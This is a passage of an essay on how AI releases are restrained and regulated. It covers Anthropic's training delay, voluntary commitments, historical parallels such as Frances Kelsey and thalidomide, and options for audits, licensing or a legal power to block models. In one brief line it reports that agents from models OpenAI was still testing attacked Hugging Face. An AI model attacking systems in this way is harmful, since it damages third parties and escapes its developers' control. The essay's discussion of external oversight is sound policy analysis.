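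Losing six weeks matters if, as Amodei writes, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The 14-day wait sets a company back much less because staff can keep using the previous model. If a new model would make research 30 per cent faster, two weeks without it would lose about three days of progress. Even the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would lose only two to three weeks. The wait is therefore more useful for examining a model than for slowing progress. Safety and security research is exempt once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use, and Anthropic itself decides which research qualifies.

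Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. The post also notes that the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in October, in the prospectus for its share listing. That disclosure makes the November essay seem less newsworthy, but the delay is probably genuine, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

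WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, as Tech Trenches notes, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months in 2026. The company had also held back its first chatbot, which it finished in the summer of 2022 and kept testing. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later.

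### What voluntary restraint shows

These decisions show that companies do not always launch when they can. They are weaker evidence about what a company will do when it has fallen behind and has nothing else to sell. The public also hears mainly about the holds that companies choose to announce.

Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, and researchers and employees told her they feared that executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic pointed to its training delay and added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This limits what any power to stop a release can achieve, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from models that OpenAI was still testing.

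Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi sees no explanation of how the company would find that out. Thiokol's managers would presumably have promised to stop an unsafe launch too. Deciding what evidence would be enough to stop is harder, and Anthropic makes that decision alone.

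Amodei now argues that voluntary commitments are insufficient because one careless developer can endanger everyone. Chris Lehane of OpenAI had made a similar admission in September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), he writes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and asks for mandatory national rules.

### Giving someone outside the power to refuse

Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, used such a power to keep thalidomide off the American market. In September 1960 Richardson-Merrell asked the agency to approve the drug, a sedative already popular in Europe. The law then allowed a drug to go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey objected that the safety data were inadequate, and kept objecting for more than a year while the company pressed her to approve it. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to severe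 birth defects. It harmed over 10,000 children worldwide, but the FDA counted only 17 in the United States.

Frances Kelsey, who reviewed thalidomide for the FDA, did not have to prove that the drug was dangerous. She was independent of the company, which could not sell the drug in the United States without the agency's approval. Roger Boisjoly, the contractor's engineer who opposed the Challenger launch, had none of these advantages. Congress strengthened the FDA's powers in 1962, and the number of new drugs then fell by more than half. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the stricter rules did patients more harm than good, though others attribute much of the fall to different causes. Outside vetoes prevent some disasters, but they also delay some benefits, and the harm from those delays is harder to see.

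**Audits** are the mildest option. An outsider checks whether the company did what it promised, which would address the complaint that nobody can verify Anthropic's dates. But auditors cannot stop a release themselves, and a company can meet the written requirements without following their intent. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another for its own use. He doubts that anyone could write requirements for a risk report that an unwilling company would find hard to game.

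Under **licensing**, a developer would need permission to train or sell the most capable models, and could lose it. This gives a regulator influence before there is a product to block. Licensing each version would suit models released annually better than the office agent, which has monthly versions, so for fast-changing systems the regulator might instead license the developer and its update procedure. The usual objection is that newcomers, unlike incumbents, cannot afford the lawyers. For this reason, Lehane wants the rules to apply only to the few richest laboratories. In an online reaction quoted by Freedom Bunker, the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam answers that such rules still let those laboratories write the terms and keep newcomers out.

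The strongest proposal is **a legal power to block**. *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, June 2026) reported Amodei's call for mandatory testing. His November version, as Mathur describes it, would have government agencies or licensed outsiders test frontier models, and would let regulators stop training and internal use as well as sale. Of the three options, only this one would let regulators overrule a chief executive who had overruled everyone else. It would also change the incentives for two rivals who would both rather wait, because neither could win customers by releasing first if a rule held both back.

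Le Pogam mainly objects that the regulator becomes a single point of failure, and that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials. The government suspended Fable 5 without giving a specific reason, which gives this objection some support. The FAA failed in the opposite way with the 737 MAX: it had full power to refuse the aircraft but left too much of the judgement to the manufacturer. A blocking power would therefore need a published standard, written reasons, a deadline and an appeal.

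American law would not bind developers in China, where companies release the weights of capable models almost monthly. Amodei replies that American companies are generally six to twelve months ahead and that export controls can protect that lead. If he is right, blocking a release for two or three months would not erase the lead, but a series of such blocks might.

Somebody also has to decide what happens when the regulator misses a deadline. Before 1962, an American drug could go on sale if the FDA didn't respond in time, so Kelsey had to keep objecting to keep thalidomide off the market. An understaffed regulator would let dangerous models through under that rule, and would hold up safe ones if a missed deadline meant refusal. For the office agent, whose version from last month is still running, a missed deadline could reasonably mean approval for retraining on another month's data and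 refusal for permission to pay invoices.
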